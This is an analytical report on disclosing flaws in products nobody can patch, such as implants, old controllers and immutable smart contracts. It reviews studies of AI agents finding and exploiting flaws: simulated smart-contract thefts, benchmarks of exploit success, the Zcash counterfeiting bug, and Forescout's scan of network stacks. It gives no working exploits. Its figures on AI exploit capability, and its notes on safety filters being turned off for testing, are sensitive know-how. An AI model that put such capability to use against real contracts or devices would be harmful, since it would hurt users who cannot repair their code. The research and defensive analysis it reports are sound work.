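MedSec, a small security company, found flaws in St. Jude Medical's implanted heart devices and the bedside monitors that communicate with them. Instead of telling St. Jude, it took the findings to Muddy Waters, an investment firm that was betting St. Jude's share price would fall, and agreed to be paid based on the firm's profit. Muddy Waters published its report in August 2016 without the technical details needed to repeat the attacks. St. Jude denied the claims and sued for defamation. Researchers at the University of Michigan said that some of the evidence did not show what the report claimed.

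Patients received contradictory advice. A cardiologist on MedSec's board recommended unplugging the monitors, while the FDA told patients to keep using their devices as instructed. Unplugging them carried its own risk, because the monitors let doctors notice heart problems early. In January 2017 the FDA confirmed that the monitors had flaws, and St. Jude released a fix. In August the FDA approved an update for the pacemakers themselves, about 465,000 of which were in use in the United States.

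MedSec defended its choice by arguing that St. Jude had a history of neglecting security, and the eventual patches lend this some support. But the patches came because St. Jude still existed and had a regulator. If a finder had published the same vague warning about a device from a defunct maker, nobody would have been obliged to respond. A body that patients or owners already trust should therefore check the evidence in private before they see a warning about such a product. The finder should also have nothing to gain from alarm.

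The US government's warning about encryption on 2 December was closer to that model. The NSA knew what Anthropic and OpenAI had found, which had not been made public. According to VandeHei, the agency issued the warning sooner than even the companies expected, then gave businesses specific guidelines. The advice was to move to post-quantum cryptography, which owners could do without knowing the weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI say they consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when.

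General advice like this tells attackers little. More precise advice is more useful to owners but reveals more, since telling them to switch off one feature also tells attackers which feature to examine. General advice to isolate the device is enough for most old equipment, but a hospital that needs to keep the device connected needs more detail.

### Telling the owners privately

The finder could warn only the product's owners, to avoid informing attackers. ICS-CERT, the US government's former response team for industrial systems, did something like this for years. It first posted some advisories on a restricted portal, where registered owners could read them and protect their equipment, and later published them on its public website. Only registered owners got the early warning, and the secrecy was temporary.

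A flaw is harder to keep secret when more people are told about it. Microsoft runs a programme that gives selected security companies early information about flaws so that they can prepare protections. In 2012 it expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its confidentiality agreement after attack code for a Windows flaw appeared online. The programme had only dozens of members, all bound by contract, and Microsoft was about to ship a patch. If an unpatchable product had 5,000 owners, far more people would need to be told, and they would have to keep the flaw secret until the last unit was scrapped.

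Often there is no list of the people affected. A closed company's sales records may be lost, and many of its products will have new owners. With smart contracts, the finder can see every user's account address but usually can't contact the user privately. In a few cases, finders have therefore moved the money to safety before announcing anything.

Embargoed flaws may also leak through AI services. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Walton, 2026) quotes an April message in which the open-source maintainer Jeremy Stanley worried that developers who use public AI services to write fixes are feeding embargoed flaws into future training data. Stanley gave no example of this happening, and many business contracts forbid such training. He was also tempted to assume that others can easily find any flaw that a model has found, and to stop embargoing such flaws. That would be a reasonable policy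 for a project that can ship a fix within days.

Private notice works best when a product has few owners who are easy to find, as when forty utilities run one model of turbine controller. Those owners can learn the details of the flaw, compare protections and keep it secret for some months. A consumer router has so many owners that notifying them all would effectively make the details public.

### Proof without the content

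Google's quantum computing group tried a newer method of disclosure in March 2026. It had found a way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic-curve cryptography with fewer qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Bitcoin, Ethereum and many other systems use this cryptography to prove who may spend money. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) estimates that the attack would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the earlier estimate. The group consulted the US government, then published the estimate but not the quantum circuits, the sequences of operations that the attack would run.

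To show that the circuits existed, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) published a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a reader that a statement is true while revealing almost nothing else. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* describes how they made it. They wrote a public program that takes a secret circuit, runs it on about 9,000 random inputs, checks the answers and counts the circuit's operations. The program derives the inputs from the circuit itself, so the researchers could not simply choose easy ones. They ran the program inside software that produces a mathematical certificate that the program ran correctly, and anyone can check the certificate without seeing the circuit.

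Researchers had suggested such proofs for ordinary software flaws before, but apparently demonstrated them on flaws that were already public. Google used one to announce a new result. Babbush and colleagues gave a reason particular to cryptocurrencies for offering a proof and not just a warning. The value of a cryptocurrency depends on public confidence, so an unsupported claim that someone can break it could do damage even if the claim were false.

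Two weeks later the security company Trail of Bits published a proof that appeared to beat Google's result on every measure, although the company had no better circuit. Its *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that the company forged the proof by exploiting mistakes in Google's checking program. Google corrected the program, and its scientific result stands. The episode shows that readers of such a proof trust the software that checks it instead of the experts who vouch for it. It also supports publishing that software, since Trail of Bits needed Google's released code to find the mistakes.

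A proof of this kind could have shortened the argument over whether the St. Jude flaws existed, but doctors would still have needed to know how likely an attack was and whether to unplug the monitors. The owner of a flawed pump also needs to know what to disconnect, so a proof is useful mainly as support for a warning. Trail of Bits adds that a proof does not replace eventual disclosure, which lets defenders use the details and other researchers build on them.

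Babbush and colleagues justify withholding the circuits by pointing out that people who find vulnerabilities already allow longer embargoes for hardware flaws and other flaws that are hard to fix. This works for most cryptocurrency users, because they can move to new cryptography and the embargo can then end. But up to 2.3 million bitcoin are in dormant accounts with exposed keys, and many of their owners have died or lost access. Nobody can move those coins to safety without changing Bitcoin's rules or breaking the keys, so an embargo that lasted until every coin was safe might never end.

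### Saying nothing

Keeping a flaw secret is attractive when it affects many products, nobody can fix it, and attackers seem not to know about it. In 2012 three European researchers told a Swiss chip maker that they had broken the cryptography in its Megamos chip, which many car makers used to stop engines from starting without the right key. Fixing a car meant replacing parts. In 2013 Volkswagen obtained an order from the High Court in London that stopped the researchers from publishing, and their paper appeared only in 2015, with one sentence removed.

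The delay kept a method of theft out of print for two years. During that time people went on buying cars with the weak chip, not knowing they had a reason to ask for a different one or fit a steering lock. If the finder of a flaw stays silent while the product is still on sale, new or second-hand, the number of people at risk can keep growing, and none of them has agreed to the risk.

Silence is therefore easier to defend when nobody buys the product any more and its owners could do nothing with a warning. Few products meet both conditions. Even the owner of an implant that surgeons cannot safely replace may be able to turn off its wireless connection. Silence also protects owners only until someone else finds the flaw, and owners who don't know about it won't be watching for attacks. A finder who chooses silence should at least set a date to reconsider and give the evidence to someone who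 can issue a warning quickly if attacks begin.

### When a government knows

When no maker can receive a vulnerability report, it often goes to a government. Intelligence agencies use undisclosed flaws to spy on foreign targets, so an agency that is told about one may prefer to keep it secret. Melissa Hathaway, a former US cybersecurity official, discusses this tension between attack and defence in an article whose abstract Schneier reproduces in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026). She still wants governments to help coordinate disclosure nationally and internationally, and she lists unsupported legacy systems among the growing risks.

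The United States decides such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017. An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a central office run by the NSA. Other agencies with an interest have five working days to respond. They then try to agree on whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw secret, and a board drawn from about ten departments and agencies settles disputes by vote. If the government keeps a flaw secret, the board reviews the decision every year.

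The rules also allow something in between, such as giving certain organisations advice on protection without revealing the flaw. That could help owners of unpatchable equipment, who need protection more than technical details. But reviewers also have to consider how likely a patch is and how many systems would never be patched. If disclosure will not lead to a repair, it has less benefit, and an agency that wants to keep the flaw secret has a stronger case. The process also excludes flaws that the government has promised a partner not to disclose, and devices designed without any security features, which would include much of the equipment that uses Modbus.

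Outsiders cannot tell how often the government keeps flaws secret. An unclassified report says that the government disclosed 39 in the 2023 fiscal year, but not how many it kept. The best-known example is a Windows flaw that the NSA used for about five years, until a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the agency's tools and published them in April 2017. The following month, criminals used the flaw to spread WannaCry, which locked computers around the world and disrupted hospitals across England. Microsoft had already patched the supported versions of Windows. It then rushed out a patch for Windows XP, which it had stopped supporting three years earlier, but a device whose maker no longer existed would not have received one.

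A finder can reduce this risk by reporting to several bodies at once, as the AMNESIA:33 researchers did with agencies in three countries. An agency then gains less from keeping the flaw secret, because others may warn the public. The finder can also announce when owners will be warned, so that no single government controls the timing. Neither step prevents an agency from using the flaw before owners are warned.

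From 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. Both go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other protection becoming available. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the flaw and anything they can do to protect themselves.

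Dozens of security specialists objected in 2023, while the law was still a draft, that it would give governments a growing collection of unpatched flaws that they could misuse or fail to protect. The reporting duty covers only flaws that attackers are already using, which limits the size of the collection and its value for spying. China has gone further since 2021, requiring makers to report flaws to the government within two days of learning about them, even if no one is exploiting them.

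The European duty to tell users is valuable for old equipment because it covers products sold before the law took effect and does not depend on a patch. But the law excludes medical devices, which have their own rules, and it puts the duty on the manufacturer, so nobody has to report on an orphaned product. From December 2027, a manufacturer that is closing down must tell the authorities beforehand and, as far as it can, its users. Those users will at least know that no more patches are coming, and a regulator could ask for the customer list at the same time.

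## What AI has found in smart contracts

A smart contract has no manufacturer to notify a regulator or hand over a customer list, and often nobody can change it. Its compiled code is public, and many contracts hold money. A successful attacker gets that money immediately, and the loss is usually permanent. In November 2025 an attacker took more than $120 million from Balancer, an application for trading cryptocurrencies. If bug-finding AI harms people who depend on code that nobody can repair, the harm should be easiest to see in smart contracts.

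AI vulnerability discovery is also easiest to measure in smart contracts. Anyone can copy a blockchain from a past moment and let a model attack the copy without putting real money at risk. With most software, the value of a flaw has to be estimated from who uses the product and what repairs cost. In a study that Anthropic published in December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues chose smart contracts because they could measure a flaw's value by how much money an attack takes.

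### Fixed contracts, replaceable contracts and the chain's own software

Who can repair blockchain code depends on where the flaw is. Nobody can change a contract built without an upgrade mechanism, but an administrator can replace the code of a contract that has one. Developers can correct the blockchain's own software, which many computers run to decide which transactions are valid, but the correction takes effect only when enough of the people running those computers install it.

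Most known thefts from smart contracts hit contracts whose code could not be changed. *CYBERCHAINBENCH* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 541 real attacks from 2020 to 2026, and only 153 of them hit contracts with replaceable code. The share of unchangeable contracts among all contracts could be quite different. Developers can sometimes prevent a theft by replacing faulty code in time, so a list of thefts will overrepresent contracts that cannot be changed.

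Developers had published readable source code for only 425 of the 541 contracts. For the other 116, outsiders had only the compiled instructions, as with an old controller, but they could download them for free.

### Old thefts, replayed

Xiao and colleagues built a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, from 405 contracts that attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025. They gave each problem to an AI agent, a model that can use tools and work through many steps by itself. The agent had an hour with a private copy of the blockchain and succeeded if it made more than a small minimum profit. Together, ten models with eight attempts each robbed 207 of the contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated funds.

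The models' training data may have included accounts of many of these thefts, so the researchers separately tested the models on contracts that attackers exploited after that data ended. Together, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 exploited 19 of these contracts, or 56%, for up to $4.6 million. A year earlier, the best models had exploited 2%, for about $5,000. Opus 4.5 had the best individual result, exploiting 13 of the 20 contracts attacked after its own training data ended, for $3.7 million.

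The dollar totals are a poor guide to the AI's skill, because two contracts account for 92% of the $4.6 million. Anthropic found that the takings doubled every 1.3 months, but this finding depends on the same few rich contracts, and Anthropic expects the trend to level off. It also found no clear connection between a contract's complexity and how much an attack took, which depended instead on how much money the contract held. An old contract with a large balance is therefore an attractive target even if its code is complicated.

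Anthropic released the benchmark publicly. Xiao and colleagues argue that attackers already have good financial reasons to build such tools themselves, and that developers can use this one to test and fix contracts before anyone attacks. That argument is sound for contracts that have not yet launched, but not for contracts already in use that cannot be changed.

### A scan of contracts that nobody had attacked

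Every contract in a benchmark of past thefts has a serious flaw, so an agent can assume there is one to find. To remove that assurance, Xiao and colleagues ran two models on contracts with no known flaws. They started with the 9.4 million contracts put on one large blockchain between April and October 2025, and kept the 2,849 that issued a common type of token, had recent trades and published source code, and had at least $1,000 available for trading.

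Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each found two contracts with previously unknown, exploitable flaws worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5's scan cost $3,476, or about $1.22 a contract, so a thief would have made an average profit of $109 per flaw. That margin was small but already improving, as the amount of text a model had to process to build a working exploit fell by about two thirds over four generations of Claude models. One of the two contracts had held far more money in June, when exploiting its flaw could have brought in nearly $19,000.

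At these prices, finding each vulnerable contract cost $1,738 on average. That cost protected contracts holding only a few hundred dollars, much as the cost of reverse engineering used to protect obscure controllers. As models get cheaper, thieves can profitably search for contracts that hold less.

Neither flaw led to an ordinary disclosure. The developers of one contract did not answer Anthropic's message. While the researchers were arranging a rescue with SEAL, a blockchain security group, an anonymous outsider moved the money to safety and returned it to its owners. The other contract included no contact information for its developer. Four days after the models found its flaw, an attacker exploited it independently and took about $1,000. A 30-day or 90-day disclosure deadline would have made no difference in either case, because the researchers could not reach the developers.

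### Is finding or exploiting the harder step?

If a flaw is hard to exploit even for someone who knows about it, users have some time to respond after a warning, and it makes sense to let models check live contracts for flaws but not build exploits for them. If finding the flaw is the hard part, a warning that points to it gives attackers most of what they need to exploit it.

EVMbench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in February 2026 with the investment firm Paradigm and the security company OtterSec, supports the second view. Its 120 flaws come from 40 past audits on Code4rena, a site where independent reviewers compete to find mistakes in contracts. Agents had to find the flaws, repair them, and exploit some of them on a private blockchain. The best agent at finding flaws found 45.6% of them, and the best at exploiting them scored 72.2% on a selected subset. GPT-5, released six months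 earlier, scored 31.9% on the exploit tasks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Showed That AI Can Drain a Crypto Wallet… on Purpose*. The EVMbench paper concludes that "discovery, not repair or transaction construction, is the primary bottleneck".

Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) dispute this in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*. In March they ran the same tasks, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, with more combinations of models and tools, then added 22 real thefts that happened after every model they tested had been released. Huang and colleagues published their own benchmark, CyberChainBench, in June.

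| | EVMbench | Re-evaluation, same flaws | Re-evaluation, new thefts | CyberChainBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 120 flaws from 40 audits | The same 120 | 22 thefts | 541 thefts |
| Best score for finding | 45.6% | 47.5% | 65% | 37.5% |
| Best score for exploiting | 72.2% of a subset | 61.1% of a subset | 0% | 43.7%, on 200 thefts |
| Best score for repairing | Not compared here | Not tested | Not tested | 23.4%, on 94 contracts |

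EVMbench's two main scores cover different sets of flaws. Agents had to find all 120 but exploit only 24, which the designers had selected as suitable for the task. That selection may explain some of the gap between the 45.6% score for finding flaws and the 72.2% score for exploiting them. The designers' experiments with hints are better evidence of how much locating a flaw helps a model exploit it. GPT-5.2 already scored 62.5% on exploiting without help, and 76.4% when the researchers told it which mechanism was broken. Its score rose to 95.8% when they also gave it hints about how the test would grade the result, which a real attacker would not have.

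Peng and colleagues got the opposite result when they tested agents on new thefts. The best agent found 13 of the 20 flaws they could grade, but none of the five agents they tested on exploiting flaws made a profit from any of the 22 thefts, even with six hours for each. The agents mostly read code and looked up balances without settling on a plan, or gave up after several failed attempts.

All 110 attempts failed, but they cover only 22 thefts. An agent able to exploit 13% of such contracts would still fail on all 22 about one time in twenty. Chance cannot explain why an older model did so much better in Anthropic's study, exploiting 13 of 20 contracts that were new to it, but the test conditions probably can. Anthropic allowed eight attempts at each contract and supplied the code, the balances and plenty of simulated money at the start. Peng and colleagues generally ran each test once,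 and their agents had to gather more of these resources themselves. An attacker who prepares the tools well and tries repeatedly would be closer to Anthropic's conditions.

In CyberChainBench, Huang and colleagues told AI agents what type of flaw each contract had and which function contained it, then measured how much of the original thief's profit they could take. The best agent, GPT-5.5, took an average of 43.7%. Agents often failed to turn a known flaw into a theft, but they succeeded too often for users to rely on them failing. GPT-5.5 scored only 37.5% on finding flaws, though the scoring was strict. An agent had to name both the right function and the right one of five categories, so it got no credit if it understood a flaw but put it in a neighbouring category.

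Whether finding a flaw or exploiting it is harder depends on the test conditions. When deciding what to publish about a contract that cannot be patched, it is safer to assume that a precise warning will help an attacker considerably. Rules against building exploits still have some value, because many agents fail at that step.

Those rules depend on who supplies the model. Huang and colleagues used trusted-access schemes to test models with the safety filters off where they could, so an ordinary customer might get less help from GPT-5.5. But a thief shut out of the best American models could have used DeepSeek V4 Pro, a less capable Chinese model that took 36.6% of the original profits on average and cost $0.37 a contract, against $2.39 for GPT-5.5.

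### Repairs that stop everyone

Even when an administrator can replace a contract, the repair may not work. Huang and colleagues could test repairs on only 94 of their 541 contracts, because the others could not be changed or lacked published source code or suitable past transactions to test against. To pass, a repair had to stop the original attack and still allow users' legitimate past transactions. The best pass rate was 23.4%, even though the agents could study a record of the attack.

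Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked the attack in 98.9% of cases, but only 1.1% of its attempted repairs also left the contract working for ordinary users. Most protected the money by making the contract unusable. That does not repair the contract, though an administrator might accept it for a day in an emergency as a crude way of pausing the contract.

EVMbench reports a more hopeful result, with GPT-5.2 repairing 90.2% of the flaws in the test when told what was broken. But those flaws came from code under audit, and the agents did not have to keep a live contract working for its existing users. CyberChainBench is closer to the problem a contract's administrator faces, and its low scores suggest that AI could find ways into replaceable contracts more easily than it could fix them safely.

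### Known incidents and unseen code

Tests built from past incidents can overstate how well a model would do on new code, most plainly because the model may have memorized the incidents. About 36 of EVMbench's 40 audits date from before August 2025, and later models may have been trained on the published findings. Huang and colleagues found that scores for finding flaws were 12 to 16 points lower on thefts from 2025 onwards than on earlier ones. Opus 4.7's score fell from 36.3% to 20.9%. Scores for exploiting flaws fell by only 2 to 6 points. This is consistent with memorization, since a model can recall the name of a flaw from an article but still has to write a working exploit.

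The true drop may be larger. Huang and colleagues treat every theft from 2025 onwards as too recent to be in the models' training data. Anthropic's researchers, who had better information about their own company's models, counted only thefts after 1 June 2025 as too recent for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.7 is a later model, so its training data probably included some of the thefts that Huang and colleagues treated as new to it.

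In the re-evaluation, the best agent found more flaws in the 22 new thefts than in the old audits, which seems to suggest the opposite, but the two tasks are not equally hard. Each theft involved exactly one serious flaw, which a thief had already exploited, whereas an audit may contain several that nobody ever exploited. Agents found six of the 22 flaws almost every time and never found four others. The ones they missed tended to involve several contracts working together.

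Most tests also don't penalize false alarms. EVMbench and the re-evaluation count how many real flaws an agent reports, so an agent can report everything suspicious without lowering its score. Peng and colleagues note that an agent with 20 findings, only three of them real, can make more work than it saves. False alarms affect auditors more than thieves, and they don't affect the exploit scores, since an attack on a copied blockchain either makes money or fails. Peng and colleagues conclude that human auditors should stay in charge, with AI doing a first pass. One member of the team works at BlockSec, a blockchain security company that may have an interest in that conclusion, but their reported results support it for the models of early 2026.

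GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were the newest models in CyberChainBench, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have since produced stronger ones. The low scores therefore reflect what AI could do in the first half of 2026, and are not a reason to think that money in a contract is safe today.

### The Zcash flaw

The most serious public discovery of 2026 was in a blockchain's own software. Zcash is a cryptocurrency that allows private payments. Orchard, its newest private payment system at the time, hides amounts and participants but checks a mathematical proof that each payment follows the rules. In April, Shielded Labs, a group that works on Zcash, hired the security engineer Taylor Hornby to look for flaws using both AI and traditional methods. On 29 May, the day after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, Hornby used it to find a flaw that could have let someone create unlimited counterfeit coins without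 detection. Schneier on Security's *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed* describes the discovery as embarrassingly fast.

The flaw had existed since Orchard's launch in May 2022. Many of the world's best cryptographers had examined the system and missed it, according to *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* by Wilcox, McGee and Hornby. Hornby told the engineers at Zcash Open Development Lab (ZODL), who led the response. By 31 May they were talking privately with exchanges and with miners, the operators who add transactions to the blockchain, The Defiant reports. An emergency upgrade disabled Orchard on 2 June, although Wilcox and colleagues also give the date as 1 June. Computers running the upgrade rejected every transaction that used Orchard, according to Live Bitcoin News. On 3 June another upgrade turned Orchard back on with corrected code. Other types of Zcash payment kept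 working throughout.

ZODL's founder, Josh Swihart, said the first upgrade reduced the danger "without revealing the full scope of the issue", according to The Block's *ZEC rebounds 42% as ZODL founder details two-step emergency upgrade*. Disabling Orchard revealed where the problem was, but by then nobody could exploit it. A warning about a contract that cannot be changed gives attackers the same clue while they can still steal the money.

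Zcash could do this because a known group of engineers maintained the software that the whole network ran, and they could reach the important miners and exchanges privately within days. All of these people would have lost money if the coin had become worthless. They also had some practice, since this was the network's second security upgrade since its launch in 2016. The users of an abandoned contract have no such group. A community can change its whole blockchain to rescue one contract, but few contracts matter enough for anyone to propose it. Ethereum's community did this in 2016 to undo a theft, but some users rejected the change, and the split left two competing currencies.

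Wilcox and colleagues credit the discovery to Hornby's skill, custom tools, and recent AI that was "available only to white-hat security researchers", who report the flaws they find. By their account, Zcash is a good example of what giving defenders access first can achieve. An expert was already looking for flaws, and a team was ready to release the fix.

Orchard hides the details of payments, so its records cannot prove that nobody made counterfeit coins in the four years before the correction. Wilcox and colleagues think counterfeiting is unlikely, because few people could have found the flaw. The Zcash Foundation reported that the total supply was intact, but it relied on a check known as a turnstile. This counts coins as they enter and leave Orchard, so it would not reveal counterfeits still inside.

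In July, Zcash opened a replacement system, Ironwood, and began requiring coins that leave Orchard to pass through the turnstile. According to The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability*, outsiders can now audit the supply in circulation. Owners have to move their own coins, and Galaxy reported that by 30 July only about 410,000 had reached Ironwood, while 3.29 million remained in Orchard. If any of the remaining coins are counterfeit, the last people to leave could be blocked by the exit limit. A commenter under the original announcement worried that a counterfeiter who moved quickly would leave before the honest owners.

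### Thefts that people attribute to AI

Security specialists say thieves already use AI to search old contracts. One told DL News that AI had made this "cheaper, faster, and more scalable", especially for code that nobody maintains. Their claim is plausible, given what Anthropic's scan cost, but the public evidence that AI was used in particular thefts is much weaker.

The largest theft in which AI may have found the flaw is that of Truebit, which lost $26.2 million on 8 January 2026 from a contract that had been on Ethereum since 2021. Its developers had never published verified source code. BeInCrypto's *AI Pipelines Give Attackers Structural Advantage Over Crypto Defenders, Chainalysis Says* reports an analysis by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. The thief had used the same address to rob a much smaller project twelve days earlier, and Chainalysis concluded that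 the thief was "methodically searching for vulnerabilities" across many contracts. Someone using AI would probably search this way, but so could a skilled person with ordinary software. The case does show that a flaw can remain in a contract holding millions of dollars for nearly five years before anyone exploits it.

The claim about Secret Network is stronger but has less evidence behind it. OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Forces Secret Network Migration to Arbitrum* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, records the theft of $4.7 million from a bridge, a program that moves assets between blockchains. According to the entry, the attackers used AI on ageing code. However, a machine wrote the entry from press coverage, and the entry's conclusion that AI caused this theft is based on the general point that AI makes old code easier to attack. The thieves' use of AI is not well established,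 but the theft is, and so is the team's proposal to move its token to another blockchain, partly because of the growing danger from AI.

It will usually be hard to prove that a thief used AI to find a flaw. A blockchain records every payment in a theft but not how the thief found the flaw, so the lack of proven cases is only weak evidence that thieves are not using AI. A company that hosts a model can search its logs for work on a contract that someone later robbed, but it will have no logs of that work if the thief used a downloaded model.

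## What AI has found in industrial, medical and embedded devices

Pumps and building controllers are harder to test than smart contracts, which researchers can attack on a copy of the blockchain. To test a device, researchers need either the device itself or a way to run its software without it, and proving that the software has a flaw does not show what would happen to the device. The public studies of AI and physical equipment are therefore mostly about software, and the most detailed one is about components that many manufacturers share.

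### Ten components inside other companies' products

On 12 November 2026, Forescout reported a search of ten TCP/IP stacks for vulnerabilities, according to *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026). The security company, which had published the AMNESIA:33 flaws six years earlier, wanted to know what a team with a small budget could find using generally available AI models. A TCP/IP stack, such as the IPnet component behind URGENT/11, lets a device communicate over a network, and the same stack may run in industrial controllers, medical equipment and network hardware from many companies.

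*AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the fullest account. Researchers combined Anthropic's Claude models with existing security tools. Conventional scanners first marked suspicious code using 32 rules the researchers had developed with the help of records from earlier investigations. AI agents then assessed whether an attacker could exploit it. Finally, the system tried to run the software and trigger the suspected flaw, and researchers could step in to guide it.

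The search produced 362 findings. Removing duplicates left 312 candidates, and testing and review confirmed 99 as real flaws. Of these, 66 were new, and 52% of those had high or critical severity ratings.

Fewer than one in three of the candidate vulnerabilities that Forescout's system produced were confirmed when checked. Outside firms judged 94% of the findings they checked from Anthropic's work on open-source software to be real, but they saw only a selection, whereas Forescout's figure covers every candidate.

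The automated code inspection cost $935 in model fees. *AI cuts networking flaw hunting to 90 hours* (Sugue, 2026) reports an average of $2.58 per finding across all 362 raw findings, including duplicates and false alarms. Adding the estimated cost of the tests that ran the software brings the total to between $1,200 and $2,300, or roughly $12 to $23 per confirmed flaw and $18 to $35 per new one.

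Anthropic's scan of smart contracts cost far more than Forescout's work, at $1,738 for each vulnerable contract, but the model had to search thousands of contracts with no known flaws and also carry out a simulated theft. Forescout mostly chose components that researchers already knew were faulty, and it only had to confirm a flaw, not use it to break into a product.

### Where the 90 hours went

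Automated analysis took about 10 hours and checking took about 80. Some of the checking was presumably machine time, because the system ran tests itself. But if researchers paid $100 an hour had worked for just half of those 80 hours, their time would have cost $4,000, well above the highest estimate of the models' cost.

Embedded software, which is built into a device, is awkward to test because it is written to run on particular hardware. A researcher can test a suspected browser flaw on any laptop, but to test a networking component, they first need to have an environment in which it will run. Forescout's count of hours excludes the time spent building that environment.

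Forescout needed the 80 hours because it wanted an answer for all 312 candidates. An attacker could have stopped at the first usable flaw.

### Ninety hours against nine months

Forescout compared the 90 hours with about nine months of manual code analysis in Project Memoria, its earlier investigation of the same kind of component. That project included AMNESIA:33 and the 14 NicheStack flaws Forescout found with the software company JFrog.

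| | Project Memoria, 2020–2021 | November 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 14 | 10, including seven studied before |
| Flaws | 97 | 99, of which 66 were new |
| Time that Forescout compared | About nine months of manual code analysis | About 10 hours of automated analysis and 80 of checking |
| Time left out | The rest of an 18-month project | Building the system |

The two searches found almost the same number of flaws, although Forescout says another company, JSOF, found 19 of Project Memoria's 97 by itself.

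The comparison makes the AI look faster than it was, because the 90 hours cover only the use of a finished system. The researchers first had to write and refine the scanning rules, prepare the environments for running the software, and improve their instructions to the AI agents. The rules also drew on years of manual research into embedded software. A team without that experience would have needed longer or found less.

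Nine months is also hard to convert into hours of work. One person working full time for nine months puts in about 1,500 hours, which would make the new search about 17 times as fast. The ratio would be higher if several people shared the earlier work, and lower if they were also doing other things. Even a team that spent months building such a system could save time overall by using it on enough components, because it would not have to repeat all the preparation for each one.

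Sugue reports that the system found 40% of the flaws that people had already discovered in these ten components. These are presumably the 33 confirmed flaws that were not new, which would mean that people had found about 80 and the system missed about 50 of them. It missed them even though its rules came partly from the investigations that had found such flaws.

The system is therefore useful alongside human researchers, but its results are a poor guarantee that a component is safe. A manufacturer that fixed only the flaws found by a similar search could still ship many that a skilled person would notice. Human researchers had also missed many flaws. Nobody had previously reported any of the 66 new ones, though they may not all be oversights by the earlier researchers, because some may be in the three components that were new to the study.

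### Compiled code and less specialised attackers

Many of these components are old. Those in Forescout's *Project Memoria* averaged almost 20 years old, with first release dates from 1993 to 2014. Some components are proprietary, so Forescout also tested its system on compiled code. This cost about six times as much as using source code and took twice as long.

Inspecting the ten components' code cost an average of $94 per component, so at six times that price, inspecting a compiled component would cost hundreds of dollars. At these prices, obscurity offers little protection from anyone who already has a working system and knows how to use it.

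Finding flaws may also take less expertise than it did. Daniel dos Santos, Forescout's head of research, said in ITPro's *Brace yourselves for a vulnerability explosion, Forescout warns* that it "requires less specialized knowledge" with AI. Earlier in 2026, his team tested 50 models, including commercial, open-source and underground ones. All of them completed its vulnerability research tasks, whereas 55% had failed basic tasks a year before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research*. Half could also produce working exploits without help, which 93% had failed to do the previous year.

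After the November study, Dos Santos said AI had "dramatically compressed the work", but he does not think it has replaced expert researchers. Forescout used models already on general sale, so keeping Mythos from the public would not have prevented this search. A newcomer with the same models would have lacked the scanning rules and the people who knew how to write them. A security company that builds such a system therefore has to decide whether to release it, separately from the developer's decision about the model. Publishing the system could help small manufacturers check their products before sale, but it would also give attackers expertise they would otherwise have to supply themselves.

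### Discontinued products in the Forescout study

Forescout reported 54 of the 66 new flaws to vendors and maintainers. The other 12 may include flaws in software that nobody maintains or flaws the researchers were still writing up when the study appeared.

Fixes for the maintained components still have to go through each device maker. Siemens has identified affected building automation controllers in three of its product lines, while other vendors were still investigating in mid-November. Siemens can search its own records, but if a product's maker has closed, someone else would have to take a unit apart to learn whether it contains the component.

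Project Memoria found that many fixes never reached devices, which Forescout's report on the project attributes partly to "silent patching". When a supplier corrects a flaw without announcing it, device makers have no reason to hurry to adopt the new version, and some never do.

For discontinued products, Forescout recommends isolating the device in a tightly controlled part of the network. It also wants buyers to require suppliers to state how long they will support a product and to provide a software bill of materials, which lists the product's software components. Such a list would have helped owners who could not tell whether the AMNESIA:33 vulnerabilities affected their devices.

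Forescout has a commercial interest in this advice. Its chief executive, Barry Mainz, said that "containing risk, rather than patching, must be the priority" and then described how Forescout's products do that. The advice may still be right, but the company's interest is a reason to be careful with the headline comparison of 90 hours and nine months, which makes the danger look as sudden as possible. The reports of the flaws are easier to trust because outsiders can check them, and Siemens has already linked some of its products to the flaws.

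### Decades-old flaws in EPICS

Particle accelerators, telescopes and some industrial sites run their equipment with EPICS, the Experimental Physics and Industrial Control System. In October 2026, Cipher, an autonomous AI system built by Causal Security, found four flaws in the core EPICS software that were between 14.5 and 31.5 years old.

In The IT Nerd's *AI uncovers decades-old vulnerabilities in EPICS software* (2026), Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, another security company, says Cipher started with no knowledge of EPICS and took three hours and 49 minutes to find the flaws. Researchers used to spend months finding a handful of flaws in unfamiliar software, he explains, so attackers and defenders both concentrated on well-known products. By his account, the flaws lasted for decades mainly because few people had looked for them.

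That is plausible, but this is a single success. A company is more likely to announce a search that worked than one that found nothing, so the time does not show how Cipher would do on other obscure software. The time also leaves out the work of building the system, as Forescout's 90 hours does.

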